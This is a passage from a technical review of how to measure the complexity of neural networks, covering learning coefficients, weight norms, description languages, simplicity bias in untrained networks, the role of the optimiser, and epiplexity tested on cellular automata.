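Because the weights are continuous, the architecture can represent infinitely many distributions, and no code has a finite codeword for each. The two parties therefore agree on a finite grid, fine enough that every distribution lies within a divergence ε of some grid point. The codeword for a grid point takes log₂ (Vol(W)/V(ε)) bits, where Vol(W) is the volume of all permitted weights and V(ε) is the volume of those whose distributions lie within ε of the point. If V(ε) is 1/1,024 of Vol(W), the codeword takes ten bits.

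A finer grid makes the first part of the message longer, and a coarser one adds about nε bits to the second. The best ε is proportional to 1/n. Even the best-fitting distribution differs from q by about 1/n, because n examples determine q only to that precision. A finer grid would therefore only record noise.

It remains to find out how fast the volume shrinks with ε. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models that break the classical assumptions, has an answer. For small ε, the volume is approximately c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1), where λ is the learning coefficient and m, a positive integer, is its multiplicity. Putting ε = a/n, with a constant a, and taking logarithms gives the theorem of Urdshals and colleagues:

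R_n = λ log₂ n − (m − 1) log₂ log n + a remainder that stays bounded as n grows.

In a regular model, one that meets the classical assumptions, the loss rises quadratically in every direction. Each of the d weights can be off by about √ε, so the volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2. Each weight then takes ½ log₂ n bits, which is ten bits for a million examples. For the modulo-113 network, which has 227,000 weights and about 3,830 training pairs, this formula would give 1.35 million bits, still fifteen times the size of the table. Networks can have much shorter descriptions because they are degenerate. Some changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged or raise it more slowly than a quadratic would, which makes λ less than d/2.

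Urdshals and colleagues illustrate the difference with two-weight models that have learning coefficients of 1, 1/2 and 1/4. The table below uses simple loss functions with these coefficients, for weights between −1 and 1 and n = 1,000,000. Its last column is calculated from the exact area of the region where the excess loss stays below 1/n.

| Excess loss | λ | λ log₂ n | Bits from the exact area |
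|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 19.9 | 20.3 |
| w₁² | 1/2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| w₁⁴w₂² | 1/4 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

So describing two weights takes about 20, 10 or 5 bits, depending on the shape of the loss around the minimum. When the loss is w₁², w₂ has no effect and needs no bits. Multiplicity also affects the description length. The loss w₁²w₂² has the same λ as w₁² but a multiplicity of 2, and its exact area gives 7 bits instead of 10. Curvature, the basis of the older notion of flatness, matters less. Replacing w₂² with 100w₂² in the first row adds 3.3 bits for any number of examples n, whereas a difference in λ is multiplied by log₂ n.

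The preferable solution can also depend on the size of the data set, because the total length for a given minimum on n examples is approximately n times its loss plus λ log₂ n. Suppose one solution has λ = 10, and another has λ = 100 but a loss 0.01 bits per example lower. The simpler solution gives the shorter message until the data set reaches about 155,000 examples, after which the more complex one does.

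The theorem assumes that the architecture can represent q exactly and that the examples are independent draws from q. Urdshals and colleagues call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language, and suggest treating each stretch of text that fills the model's input as one example. The theorem also assumes that the loss is an analytic function of the weights, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. The common ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero, breaks this condition where its input is zero.

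### Estimating the local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes a particular trained network with weights w\*. It is defined by the same volume law, but only for weights near w\* and with the excess loss L(w) − L(w\*) in place of the divergence. If the tolerated excess loss shrinks by a factor of 16, the volume shrinks by a factor of about 16^λ, which is 16 for λ = 1, 4 for λ = 1/2 and 2 for λ = 1/4.

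Nobody can measure such volumes directly in a space of millions of dimensions. The estimator that Urdshals and colleagues use moves the weights at random around w\* and records how much the loss rises on average:

λ̂ = nβ (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w\*)).

L_n is the average loss on n examples. The expectation E is over weights drawn with probability proportional to exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖²). A larger β makes weights with high loss less likely, and a larger γ keeps the weights closer to w\*.

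With a quadratic loss, each weight raises the average loss by 1/(2nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2 per weight, or d/2 for d weights, which is the correct value for a regular model. A weight that has no effect can vary without raising the loss, so it adds nothing. In general, if the volume grows as ε^λ, the average excess loss is λ/(nβ), and the estimator returns λ.

The random weights come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which takes ordinary training steps on small batches and adds noise to each. Urdshals and colleagues note that some conditions of the theorems that guarantee correct sampling fail for neural networks. They also report that β, which should cancel out of the result, changes the estimate in practice, and that the one theoretically justified setting, β = 1/log n, doesn't give stable estimates on their models. The true LLC of large networks is known in only a few cases,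 mainly networks with purely linear layers. For language models with up to billions of weights, the estimates are in the hundreds, which they list as unrealistic. Comparisons between stages of one model's training, with the same settings throughout, are safer than the absolute figures.

The LLC also leads to a prediction about rounding. Divide the weight space into cells of side h, each with a volume of h^d. If rounding is to keep the excess loss below ε, a cell around w\* should be no larger than the region of good weights, so at most h^d ≈ ε^λ, leaving out the logarithmic factor. Each weight then has about 1/h possible values and takes log₂(1/h) bits. Solving for this gives

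bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε).

At ε = 10⁻⁶, the volume condition gives about 10, 5 and 2.5 bits per weight for the three losses in the table. But a cell can have the right volume and still not fit into the region. For the loss w₁², the region is a long, narrow strip, which requires ten bits for w₁ and none for w₂. With five bits for each weight, w₁ can be off by 0.03, and the excess loss can reach 0.001, a thousand times the tolerance. Urdshals and colleagues describe the volume condition as a surrogate and the derivation as less formal than their theorem. On language models, though, the estimated LLC and the precision that the weights need rise together over much of training.

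### Weight norm at fixed precision

Most training procedures include weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero and so favours networks with a small norm. The norm here is the sum of |θᵢ|^p over all weights θᵢ, usually with p = 2. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the smallest norm of a network that computes a function f depends only on the function's Kolmogorov complexity K(f). The weights must be multiples of a fixed step δ and stay below a fixed maximum. The network must be a looped transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly and gains one memory cell with each pass, so that it can run any program.

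Let N be the norm divided by δ^p. Every non-zero weight contributes at least 1 to N, so there are at most N of them. To write the network as a program, one can drop all units without non-zero incoming weights and list the weights that remain. Stating where each weight belongs takes about log₂ N bits, and everything else takes a number of bits proportional to N. Therefore

K(f) ≤ N log₂ N + O(N).

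The bound in the other direction comes from a construction. Take the shortest program for f and encode its bits in the pattern of zero and non-zero entries of a large, mostly empty matrix. A small circuit reads the pattern, and the rest of the network runs the program. The norm of this network satisfies

N ≤ (1 + o(1)) K(f)/log₂ K(f),

where o(1) stands for a term that vanishes as K(f) grows. Together, the two bounds show that the ratio between the smallest possible N and K(f)/log₂ K(f) approaches 1.

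Convergence is slow. For a function with a complexity of a million bits, K/log₂ K is about 50,000, but the matrix in Musat's proof would need about 376,000 non-zero entries, because the terms that eventually vanish are still large. The theorem also concerns the minimum over networks of any size, and it doesn't establish whether training gets near that minimum. For a particular network, the norm gives only an upper limit on the complexity of its behaviour, and a loose one if the norm is unnecessarily large. For example, in a network that replaces negative values with zero, doubling the weights into a hidden unit and halving those out of it changes the norm but not the function.

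If training found the best weights, weight decay would amount to a two-part code. Musat shows that, with a suitable weight decay strength, the weights that minimise loss plus penalty compress the data almost as well as the best possible combination of program and corrections. This strength grows with the logarithm of the total code length. The result doesn't extend to networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers once.

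### Networks built from short programs

Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026) show in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* that, for ordinary networks of that kind, every short program can be expressed as a network with a short description. They define a small programming language with whole-number variables, sums, comparisons, loops and simple if statements, and translate each statement into a few layers. For example, they test whether x = 0 with σ(x + 1) + σ(x − 1) − 2σ(x), where σ replaces negative numbers with zero. For whole numbers, this expression equals 1 if x is 0 and 0 otherwise.

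Addition modulo 113 takes five statements in this language: `s = a + b`, `t = (s > 112)`, `u = 113 if t else 0`, `r = s - u`, `return r`. These translate into a seven-layer network with 311 weights and biases (constants added to a unit's total), nearly all of them 0 or 1. In the ten-symbol alphabet that Chatterjee and Sudijono use to write networks, this one takes about 700 symbols, or roughly 2,300 bits. It adds every pair correctly, and its description is about 3,000 times shorter than the raw weights of the network trained on the task.

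Loops are harder to translate because an ordinary network cannot go back to an earlier layer. The construction copies the body of the loop B + 1 times, where B is an upper limit on every number that occurs while the program runs, and a switch turns off the copies that aren't needed. The network becomes very large, but its description stays short because the alphabet includes a symbol for "repeat this k times", and writing k takes only about log₂ B digits. For a program with L statements and V variables, the description length is at most c L³V² log₂ B, where c is a constant. Chatterjee and Sudijono expect that a more careful analysis would improve this bound, since most of the weights are zero.

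They also prove that a short description leads to good predictions. Among the networks that fit n random examples of the program's output, the one with the shortest description has a probability of error on a new example that is at most proportional to L³V² log B divided by n. This is because few networks have short descriptions, so it is unlikely that any of them fits many examples by luck. But finding this network would mean searching through descriptions in order of length, which ordinary training does not do.

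### What each measure depends on

These measures require different information about a network, which is one reason why they can disagree about the same one.

| Measure | Calculated from | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| List of weights, rounded or not | final weights | grows with the architecture even if the network has learned little |
| Weight norm | sizes of the final weights | matches Kolmogorov complexity only at the minimum, in looped networks |
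| LLC | loss at weights near the final ones | multiplies log₂ n and is not itself a number of bits; estimates depend on settings |
| Prequential code | losses during training | includes the entropy of the data |
| Requential code | teacher and student during training | describes the student; keeps what the network forgot |

Qiu and colleagues give the example of a model with billions of weights that starts from random values and trains on only a few examples. Its weights are typically neither mostly zero nor easy to round very coarsely, so any code that describes them directly is long. A code for the training run needs only the seed, the training procedure and the few examples. Without the seed, the starting weights would look like billions of random numbers, so the short description depends on knowing how the network was made.

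Two networks with identical final weights have the same norm and the same LLC on the same data, but their requential codes differ if one took a less direct path to those weights during training. Rescaling a hidden unit changes the norm but not the true LLC, because stretching the weight space multiplies volumes by a constant without changing the exponent that defines the LLC.

The measures also differ in what they describe. The requential code reproduces every weight of the student, so its length plus that of the agreed training procedure is an upper limit on the description length of the student's mechanism. Musat's theorem is about behaviour, since it takes the smallest norm among all networks that compute the same function. The LLC measures how precisely the weights must be set to keep the loss low, so it fits neither category. A different architecture with the same behaviour can have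 a different LLC.

### How the description language changes the ranking

Any comparison of description lengths also depends on the language. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a description language as any assignment of lengths ℓ(f) to predictors f for which Σ 2^(−ℓ(f)) ≤ 1. This condition ensures that a code with these lengths exists and that at most 2^k predictors have a length of k bits or less. Parameter counts fit the definition if every weight has a fixed number of bits. Restricting predictors to a permitted class also fits, because every predictor outside the class can be given infinite length.

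Whether a rule has a shorter description than a list of its results can depend on the repetition sign of Chatterjee and Sudijono. Their example is a program that tests whether a number up to N is prime by multiplying all pairs of smaller numbers. The program has three nested loops, and its numbers can reach B = N². With the repetition sign, the description of the corresponding network grows in proportion to log N. A network that stores a list of all the primes needs a description that grows in proportion to N, so for large N the rule is simpler than the list. Without the sign, the description must contain all the copies in full, about B³ = N⁶ of them, and the list is simpler. The theorem that description lengths in two languages differ by at most a constant does not apply here, because it covers only languages that can express every program, including a loop.

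Even when both languages can express a rule, limited training data may favour a different rule. Yang, Li and colleagues consider a network meant to recognise strings of zeros followed by equally many ones. If the training set contains all strings of up to four bits, only 01 and 0011 qualify, and a list of these two can be shorter than a general rule for counting. The rule would be shorter than the list in a language with a ready-made symbol for the pattern. With training strings of up to 100 bits, the list would contain fifty strings totalling 2,550 bits, and the rule would be shorter in almost any reasonable language.

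Yang, Li and colleagues apply this to language models that solve a problem by dividing it into subproblems. One kind of model reads everything written so far, while the other, the recursive model, reads only the subproblem it is working on. For the recursive model, every rule that depends on the surrounding text has infinite description length. They prove that a model that reads everything can imitate any recursive rule with at most a constant factor more weights. The guarantee on the error therefore changes by little more than a constant factor when the test problems come from the same distribution as the training problems. But the model that reads everything may have a shorter rule available, such as copying a value that happens to equal the answer in the training data, and this rule fails on other problems.

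In their experiment, two six-layer transformers, one of them recursive, learned to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions modulo 10 from solutions of limited length. Both were nearly perfect on new problems within that length. When the full solution was 1.5 to 2 times the limit, the recursive model answered 99.6 per cent of problems correctly and the other model 14.2 per cent. The result agrees with the theory but does not isolate the effect of the description language, because the recursive model also read much shorter inputs. The recursive model's accuracy fell to 76.4 per cent on problems with the longest solutions, where some subproblems were longer than any in training.

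## Untrained networks: the complexity an architecture supplies

An architecture can favour some functions over others before training starts. To isolate this effect, researchers draw all of a network's weights at random, measure the complexity of the function it computes, and repeat this many times. Because this involves no training data or optimiser, any pattern in the results must come from the architecture and the distribution of the random weights.

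The simplest case, which can be worked out by hand, is a single unit with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, that answers yes if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive and no otherwise. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, so 128 answers describe its behaviour completely. If all seven weights are negative, the unit always answers no. When each weight is independently drawn and equally likely to be positive or negative, this happens on average once in 128 draws. Choosing each answer by coin toss would produce 128 noes only once in 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, attempts. The unit is far more likely to do so because it needs only seven negative weights to make all 128 answers no.

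### A network with seven inputs

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis applied the method to a network with seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one yes-or-no output. The network has 2,001 weights and biases and can compute almost all of the 2¹²⁸ possible functions. They sampled up to ten billion sets of weights and counted how often each function appeared.

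Some functions appeared very often, whereas a sample of this size would almost certainly contain no repeats if all functions were equally likely. The frequencies fitted Zipf's law, under which the function in rank r has a probability of about 1/(89r), where 89 is the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸. The most common function therefore accounts for about 1.1 per cent of the draws and the hundredth for 0.011 per cent. If the law holds for every rank, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but only about ten of these are observable in ten billion draws. Gaussian and uniform distributions of the weights gave nearly the same curve.

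### Lempel–Ziv complexity

To test whether the common functions were also simple, Valle Pérez and colleagues used Lempel–Ziv complexity as a computable substitute for Kolmogorov complexity. Lempel–Ziv complexity is low for strings that mostly repeat earlier parts of themselves. The procedure reads a string from left to right and splits it into words, ending each word as soon as it differs from every piece that has occurred before.

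For example, the parity function of three inputs outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. With the inputs in numerical order from 000 to 111, its outputs are 01101001. The first word is 0, and the second is 1, which is also new. The next 1 has occurred before, so the piece grows to 10, which is new. After that, 1 and 10 have both occurred, so the piece grows to 100. The final 1 ends the string, which gives 0 · 1 · 10 · 100 · 1, or five words.

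For a string of n bits that is not all zeros or all ones,

K_LZ = log₂ n × (words read forwards + words read backwards)/2.

Parity also splits into five words when read backwards, so its complexity is 3 × 5 = 15. A constant string has complexity log₂ n by definition, which is 3 here. A repeated piece may overlap its own source, so 01010101 splits into only three words, 0 · 1 · 010101, and scores 9. A score of 15 is not a usable code length for an eight-bit string, and for strings this short the measure is useful only for ranking functions.

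For the network with seven inputs, all the functions with high probability had low Lempel–Ziv complexity. The probabilities stayed below a bound that falls exponentially,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b),

where K̃(f) is the measured complexity, and a and b depend on the network and the measure but not on the function.

A coding argument explains the form of this bound. A program containing the architecture and the weight distribution could calculate the probability of every function and give each one a codeword of about log₂ 1/P(f) bits. The program and the codeword together describe f, so K(f) is at most log₂ 1/P(f) + c, where c is roughly the length of the program. Rearranging gives P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c), which means that a very common function must be simple. But the bound would also hold if every function had a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸, so it took the experiment to show that some functions are common.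 The constant c is also not negligible for strings of only 128 bits, so the theory is a guide rather than a proof.

Valle Pérez and colleagues also varied the number of hidden layers. Going from none to two produced more complex functions, probably because the network could express more of them. With five and eight layers, the draws shifted back towards simple functions. In a larger test, they used a convolutional network, a type designed for images, to label 1,000 pictures from the CIFAR-10 collection. They estimated the probability of each labelling under random weights, and again the more probable labellings were simpler.

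### How strong the preference has to be

These experiments left open whether trained networks predict well because of their preference for simple functions or because of some other property. Nobody had been able to change the preference much while keeping the architecture. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) did so in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, using networks with ten layers of 40 units and the tanh activation function, which squeezes every value into the range from −1 to 1. In such networks, drawing the random weights from a wider distribution weakens the preference. Once the distribution is wide enough, the network becomes chaotic, meaning that small differences between two inputs grow from layer to layer until the outputs are unrelated.

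The width parameter σ_w ranged from 1 to 8. At σ_w = 1, on the border of the chaotic regime, random draws gave functions of all complexities about equally often. This is because there are about 2^K functions of complexity K, each with a probability of about 2^(−K), so the two factors cancel.

If the preference for simple functions is slightly weaker, most draws are complex. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, describes the chaotic regime by P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK) with a below 1. If a is 0.9, a particular function with a complexity of 120 bits is 2⁹⁰ times less likely than one with 20 bits. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ times as many functions with 120 bits, so a draw is about a thousand times more likely to produce one of them. Mingard and colleagues estimate that at σ_w = 8 the simplest functions are still 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function. Even so, each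 would appear only about once in 30 trillion draws, and nearly all draws are complex.

They then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 answers and tested them on the other 64, with 1,000 random starts. The chaotic network (σ_w = 8) did much worse than the σ_w = 1 network on simple target functions, and both did poorly on very complex ones. The σ_w = 1 network usually learned a function simpler than the target, while the chaotic network usually learned a more complex one. With 100 training answers for one target, 10,000 samples included no solution with a complexity below about 70 at σ_w = 8 and none above about 70 at σ_w = 1. A learner that picked at random among the functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

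This is stronger evidence than a correlation at random weights, because the same architecture predicted well or badly depending on the strength of its preference. However, no one uses wide tanh weights in practice, and they could also make training harder in other ways.

### Components that raise or lower complexity

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, extended the method to inputs that vary continuously. They gave random networks two inputs between −1 and 1, evaluated them on a regular grid, and treated the outputs as a greyscale picture. One of their measures is the average frequency in the picture. A Fourier transform expresses the picture as a sum of waves, and the measure weights each frequency k by the size of its coefficient c_k:

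C = Σ k c_k / Σ c_k.

If 90 per cent of the total is at frequency 1 and 10 per cent at frequency 10, C is 1.9. A second measure uses polynomials of increasing order instead of waves, and a third is the number of entries in a Lempel–Ziv dictionary. The three measures agreed closely.

Random ReLU networks produced smooth pictures at every depth and weight scale that Teney and colleagues tried, with almost no variation between draws. A ReLU unit doubles its output when its input doubles, so scaling up all weights and biases stretches the function without adding wiggles. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activation functions, larger weights and more layers raised the complexity sharply. The number of units per layer had no effect.

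Other components also affected complexity. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept it among the lowest values for all activation functions. Layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer to a fixed mean and spread, removed the effect of weight scale. Multiplying internal values by one another, as attention does, raised complexity. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preferred frequency, whose random functions look like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network, but they found it practically useless.

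So a preference for simple functions is a property of particular designs. *Neural Redshift* suggests that researchers settled on ReLU units and residual connections partly because they suit real data, in which simple patterns are common. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) accepts that this preference works well on average, but reports tasks where activation functions with other preferences work better.

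### Untrained transformers

Teney and colleagues also tested GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with random weights. Starting from one random token, they generated 100 tokens by always choosing the most probable next one. They repeated this 1,000 times, with new weights each time, and averaged the Lempel–Ziv complexity of the sequences. The standard design produced fairly simple sequences. ReLU units made them simpler, while tanh and sine units made them more complex, as in the small networks.

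*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that an untrained transformer prefers certain tokens over others by orders of magnitude, even when the input is a random sequence. The architecture pushes the internal representations of different inputs towards a common direction, and the random starting weights determine that direction. A strong preference for a few tokens would by itself make the generated text repetitive, so the low complexity of GPT-2's sequences need not reflect a preference for simple rules of language.

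The favoured tokens differ between random seeds, so the architecture explains why an untrained network favours some tokens but not which ones. Traces of this initial bias persist through extensive training, and *Transformers Are Born Biased* uses them to distinguish models that differ only in their seed.

### What measures of behaviour miss

All the measures so far depend only on a network's answers, but they can rank the same functions differently. The table compares five functions of three inputs. Entropy depends on the proportion of yes answers. Sensitivity is the share of single-input changes that alter the answer. The critical sample ratio, which Valle Pérez and colleagues used for the CIFAR-10 pictures, is here the share of combinations of input values for which changing at least one of the single inputs alters the answer.

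| Function | Answers | Lempel–Ziv | Entropy | Sensitivity | Critical sample ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always no | 00000000 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy the first input | 00001111 | 9 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Copy the second input | 00110011 | 12 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Majority | 00010111 | 12 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Parity | 01101001 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Copying the second input is no harder than copying the first, but it has a higher Lempel–Ziv complexity because of the order in which the table lists the inputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and consider it negligible when the order is simple. The last four functions all have the same entropy. Majority has a lower critical sample ratio than copying but a higher sensitivity. The measures do correlate across larger samples of functions, but Lempel–Ziv complexity can still greatly overestimate the complexity of a string such as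 the digits of π, which a short program can print although they contain few repetitions.

Frequency depends on how the inputs are encoded. Addition modulo 113 has a high frequency if the network receives a and b as magnitudes, because the answer repeatedly jumps from 112 to 0. The transformer that learned this task received each number as a separate symbol, for which "frequency in the input" has no obvious meaning.

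Effective degrees of freedom measure how closely a fitted model follows its training labels. *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom* (Zhou and Landsittel, 2026) adapts one version, generalised degrees of freedom, to yes-or-no labels. The method flips a few labels, refits the network, and records how much the fitted value for each flipped example moves with its label. It repeats this many times for all examples, then adds up each example's average response. A model that always predicts the overall proportion of yes labels has one degree of freedom, because each of the n labels moves its own prediction by 1/n. A model that memorises every label has n degrees of freedom.

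Their networks had a single hidden layer. One simulation used 200 examples and a network with three inputs and five hidden units, which makes 26 parameters. With 100 repetitions and between one and 20 labels flipped at a time, such a calculation needs between 1,000 and 20,000 fits, far too many for a large model. Zhou and Landsittel report that two alternative measures, which rely on assumptions about the likelihood, agree with this one only when the fitted model describes the data adequately. The measure can't isolate the architecture's contribution, because it requires fitted values, which an untrained network doesn't have, and these depend on the training procedure and the data as well as the architecture.

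None of these measures reveals the mechanism. Sensitivity shows which inputs matter but not how the network combines them, and a network that computes a low-frequency function can have any number of redundant units. Degrees of freedom can show that a training procedure memorises its labels, but not where or how the network stores them.

A random network's behaviour can be much simpler than its parameters. When the network with 2,001 weights and biases answers no to every input, its behaviour has a Lempel–Ziv complexity of 7, the lowest possible value. Storing its parameters at 32 bits each takes about 64,000 bits. But in a code based on volume, like the one for the LLC, identifying the region of weights that compute a function f takes log₂ 1/P(f) bits, or about 6.5 bits for the most common function. Random sampling therefore favours behaviours that many weight settings produce, but it doesn't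 favour orderly computation inside the network.

### From random weights to trained networks

Training could preserve the preference found at random weights or override it. The simplest hypothesis is that training picks a function from among those that fit the data, in proportion to their probability at random weights. If S is the training set and P(S) is the total probability of all functions that fit it, then

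P(f | S) = P(f)/P(S)

for every function that fits, and zero for the rest. Under this hypothesis, the preference carries over in full, but it applies only to what the data leave open. If the training set fixes 64 of 128 answers, 2⁶⁴ functions remain. If it fixes 118, only 1,024 remain. And if the labels are coin tosses and the network fits them all, its behaviour will be complex whatever the architecture prefers.

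Valle Pérez and colleagues tested the hypothesis with training sets of 118 answers. For each function, they compared how often two training methods found it with its probability under a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches infinitely wide random networks. The frequencies and probabilities agreed closely, with some scatter, but the agreement was much worse when the calculation assumed a narrower distribution of weights. They did not use ordinary stochastic gradient descent because it did not reach zero error on this task.

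Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, the preprint of the 2025 article, predicted the complexity of trained networks from both the architecture and the data. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random training examples with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is about one in 850 for ε = 0.1 and m = 64. They multiplied this factor by the probability of each complexity level at random weights, and the result was a good prediction for several targets and training set sizes. On the image collections MNIST and CIFAR-10, drawing the random weights from a wider distribution and adding layers again made tanh networks predict less accurately. These networks were too large for the full calculation, so the evidence is only that the pattern is similar.

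Experiments in *Neural Redshift* support the same conclusion. Teney and colleagues trained networks to decide whether the sum of several integers, taken modulo 10, 7 or 4, falls in the lower half of the range. A smaller modulus means a higher frequency. ReLU networks fitted the training data for all three moduli but predicted new examples well only for modulo 10. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three versions when Teney and colleagues suitably scaled the inputs to those functions. Higher frequencies needed a larger scale. Not every activation function succeeded, so a matching level of complexity is not enough.

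In another test, a band of colour next to a handwritten digit indicated the correct answer during training. Networks biased towards simple functions relied on the colour. Networks biased towards functions of intermediate complexity learned the digit best, and those biased towards still more complex functions learned it less well.

Teney and colleagues tested whether a trained network's complexity depends on the particular function it computes before training or only on the architecture's general bias. They took an architecture biased towards simple functions and started training from unusual weights that computed a complex one. The trained networks were not complex. The complexity of an untrained network therefore indicates the architecture's bias, but it doesn't cause the complexity of the trained network.

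The link is weakest for networks that undergo feature learning, meaning that their internal representations change substantially during training. Mingard's thesis finds that training wide networks approximates the formula for P(f | S), but that the approximation breaks down where feature learning begins. The circle in the modulo-113 network is a learned representation of this kind, and sampling random weights gives no direct information about how such representations form.

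### The dispute over the optimiser

Researchers disagree about how much of trained networks' preference for simple functions comes from gradient descent. Some of the evidence for the architecture's role comes from experiments that don't use gradient descent. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues showed that networks found without gradients can generalise about as well as those found by gradient descent, if they fit the training data. Teney and colleagues obtained the same result with a different loss function, but not when they used an architecture with no preferred frequency. They conclude that low loss is not enough for good generalisation, which also depends on how the network's weights map to functions.

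In the supplement to the 2025 article, Mingard, Rees and colleagues distinguish why networks generalise at all from how to improve one that already does. Changing the batch size, the number of examples per training step, can alter accuracy by up to five percentage points, which matters in practice. But Gaussian processes generalise nearly as well without gradient descent. They argue that showing the optimiser is the main cause of generalisation would require finding other methods that fit the data equally well but generalise much worse.

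Even the work that supports an explanation based on architecture contains evidence that training matters too. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the variance of trained networks' weights was about ten times smaller than they had assumed in their calculations. When they used the measured variance, their upper bounds on the error rose above 50 per cent, which is too high to be useful for a yes-or-no question. They suggest that gradient descent may favour better solutions than random sampling would. Mingard's thesis reports that, in a simplified network with discrete weights, weight decay strengthens the preference for functions with short logical formulas and improves generalisation significantly.

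The choice of optimiser can change how learning proceeds. Gradient descent with very small steps learns one main direction in the data at a time in networks made only of linear layers, and activates one head at a time in a simplified form of attention. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows that a simplified version of Muon, an optimiser used for large models, removes both patterns. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) analyses SAM, an optimiser that looks for weights whose neighbours also have low loss. When used to train transformers, SAM learns the directions in the data more evenly than gradient descent does. The paper calls this a lower simplicity bias and credits it with better generalisation, whereas the work on random networks attributes good generalisation to a strong simplicity bias.

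The contradiction is partly verbal, because "simplicity bias" refers to the order in which training picks up parts of the data in the studies of Muon and SAM, but to the complexity of the whole function in the studies of random networks. An optimiser could learn all directions at once and still end with a simple function. The experiments with small networks are good evidence that the architecture can supply a strong preference for simple functions without gradient descent, but they don't rule out a further contribution from the optimiser. The effects of architecture and optimiser are much harder to separate in language models, because it isn't feasible to draw random weights until a model fits its training text.

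## Experiments with data from known simple rules

Nobody knows the shortest description of the process that produces English text, so nobody can tell whether a language model contains more structure than its source. With artificial data, an experimenter can make this comparison by writing a rule of a few bits or a few lines, generating examples from it, training a network on them, and comparing the description length of what the network learned with that of the rule. The comparison needs a measure that limits computation, because Kolmogorov complexity can never show a gain in structure over the rule.

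### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Finzi and colleagues define such a measure for a random data set X of n bits and a time limit T. A permitted model is a program P that can do two things within T steps: calculate the probability it gives to any particular data set, and draw a random data set from the same distribution. The best model is the one with the shortest two-part code,

P\* = argmin { |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)] },

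where |P| is the program's length in bits, E is the average over possible data sets, and the shortest program wins a tie. The two parts of this code are the epiplexity S_T and the time-bounded entropy H_T:

S_T(X) = |P\*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P\*(X)].

For n tosses of a fair coin, the best model is a short program that gives every string the same probability, so the epiplexity (S_T) is a small constant and the time-bounded entropy (H_T) is about n. If the data set is either 0101… or 1010…, with equal probability, both quantities are small. Because the coin-toss model can be used for any string of n bits, S_T + H_T never exceeds n by more than a constant. When the data consist of inputs and answers, a conditional version counts only the bits needed to predict the answers from the inputs.

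The time limit makes the biggest difference for pseudorandom generators. Such a generator takes a seed of k random bits and stretches it by a fixed calculation into n bits. No fast test can tell the result from coin tosses, except with a tiny advantage ε. For observers limited to polynomial time, Finzi and colleagues prove that the output has

n − 2 − nε < H ≤ n + c and S ≤ c + nε,

with a constant c. If a generator stretches 256 bits into a million and ε is negligible, the ordinary entropy of its output is 256 bits, but the time-bounded entropy is close to a million, and there is almost no structure to learn.

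The proof shows that a model that encoded the generator's outputs well could be used to tell them from random strings. Since probabilities add up to 1, a model can give a probability of 2^−(n−t) or more to at most 2^(n−t) strings, and a random n-bit string has at most a 2^−t chance of being one of them. If the generator's outputs were among them noticeably more often, checking the model's probability would be a fast way to recognise them, which contradicts the assumption that the generator is pseudorandom. The outputs therefore take almost n bits to encode. The total can't exceed n by more than a constant, so the model's share of it must be close to zero. The theorem depends on pseudorandom generators existing, which cryptographers assume but nobody has proved.

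The definition concerns random data sets rather than single strings. This matters because a time-limited Kolmogorov complexity would assign a pseudorandom string a complexity of only about k bits, since the shortest program may contain the seed. A model of the generator's output can't contain the seed, because the seed changes from draw to draw. Adding a time limit to sophistication doesn't work for single strings either. Finzi and colleagues show that every string would then have a sophistication below a fixed constant, because the model could always be an interpreter that runs any program up to the time limit and stops.

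### Three cellular automata

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at the same time. A cell's new state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. These three states have eight possible combinations, so a rule takes eight bits to specify, and there are 256 rules. Finzi and colleagues compared three of these rules by training transformers to predict a row of 64 cells from the row 48 steps earlier. Each starting row came from an automaton that had already run for 1,000 steps, which removed the patterns typical of a random start.

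The networks had one to nine layers and widths from 16 to 512. Finzi and colleagues used the requential code to estimate both quantities for 100 million tokens of output. This code replays a network's training on samples from a teacher. In the table, XOR gives 1 if exactly one of two values is 1.

| Rule | New state of a cell | Training loss | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
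| 15 | the opposite of its left neighbour | falls quickly, then stays level | low | low |
| 30 | left XOR (cell OR right) | does not fall | low | high |
| 54 | cell XOR (left OR right) | falls slowly throughout | high | medium |

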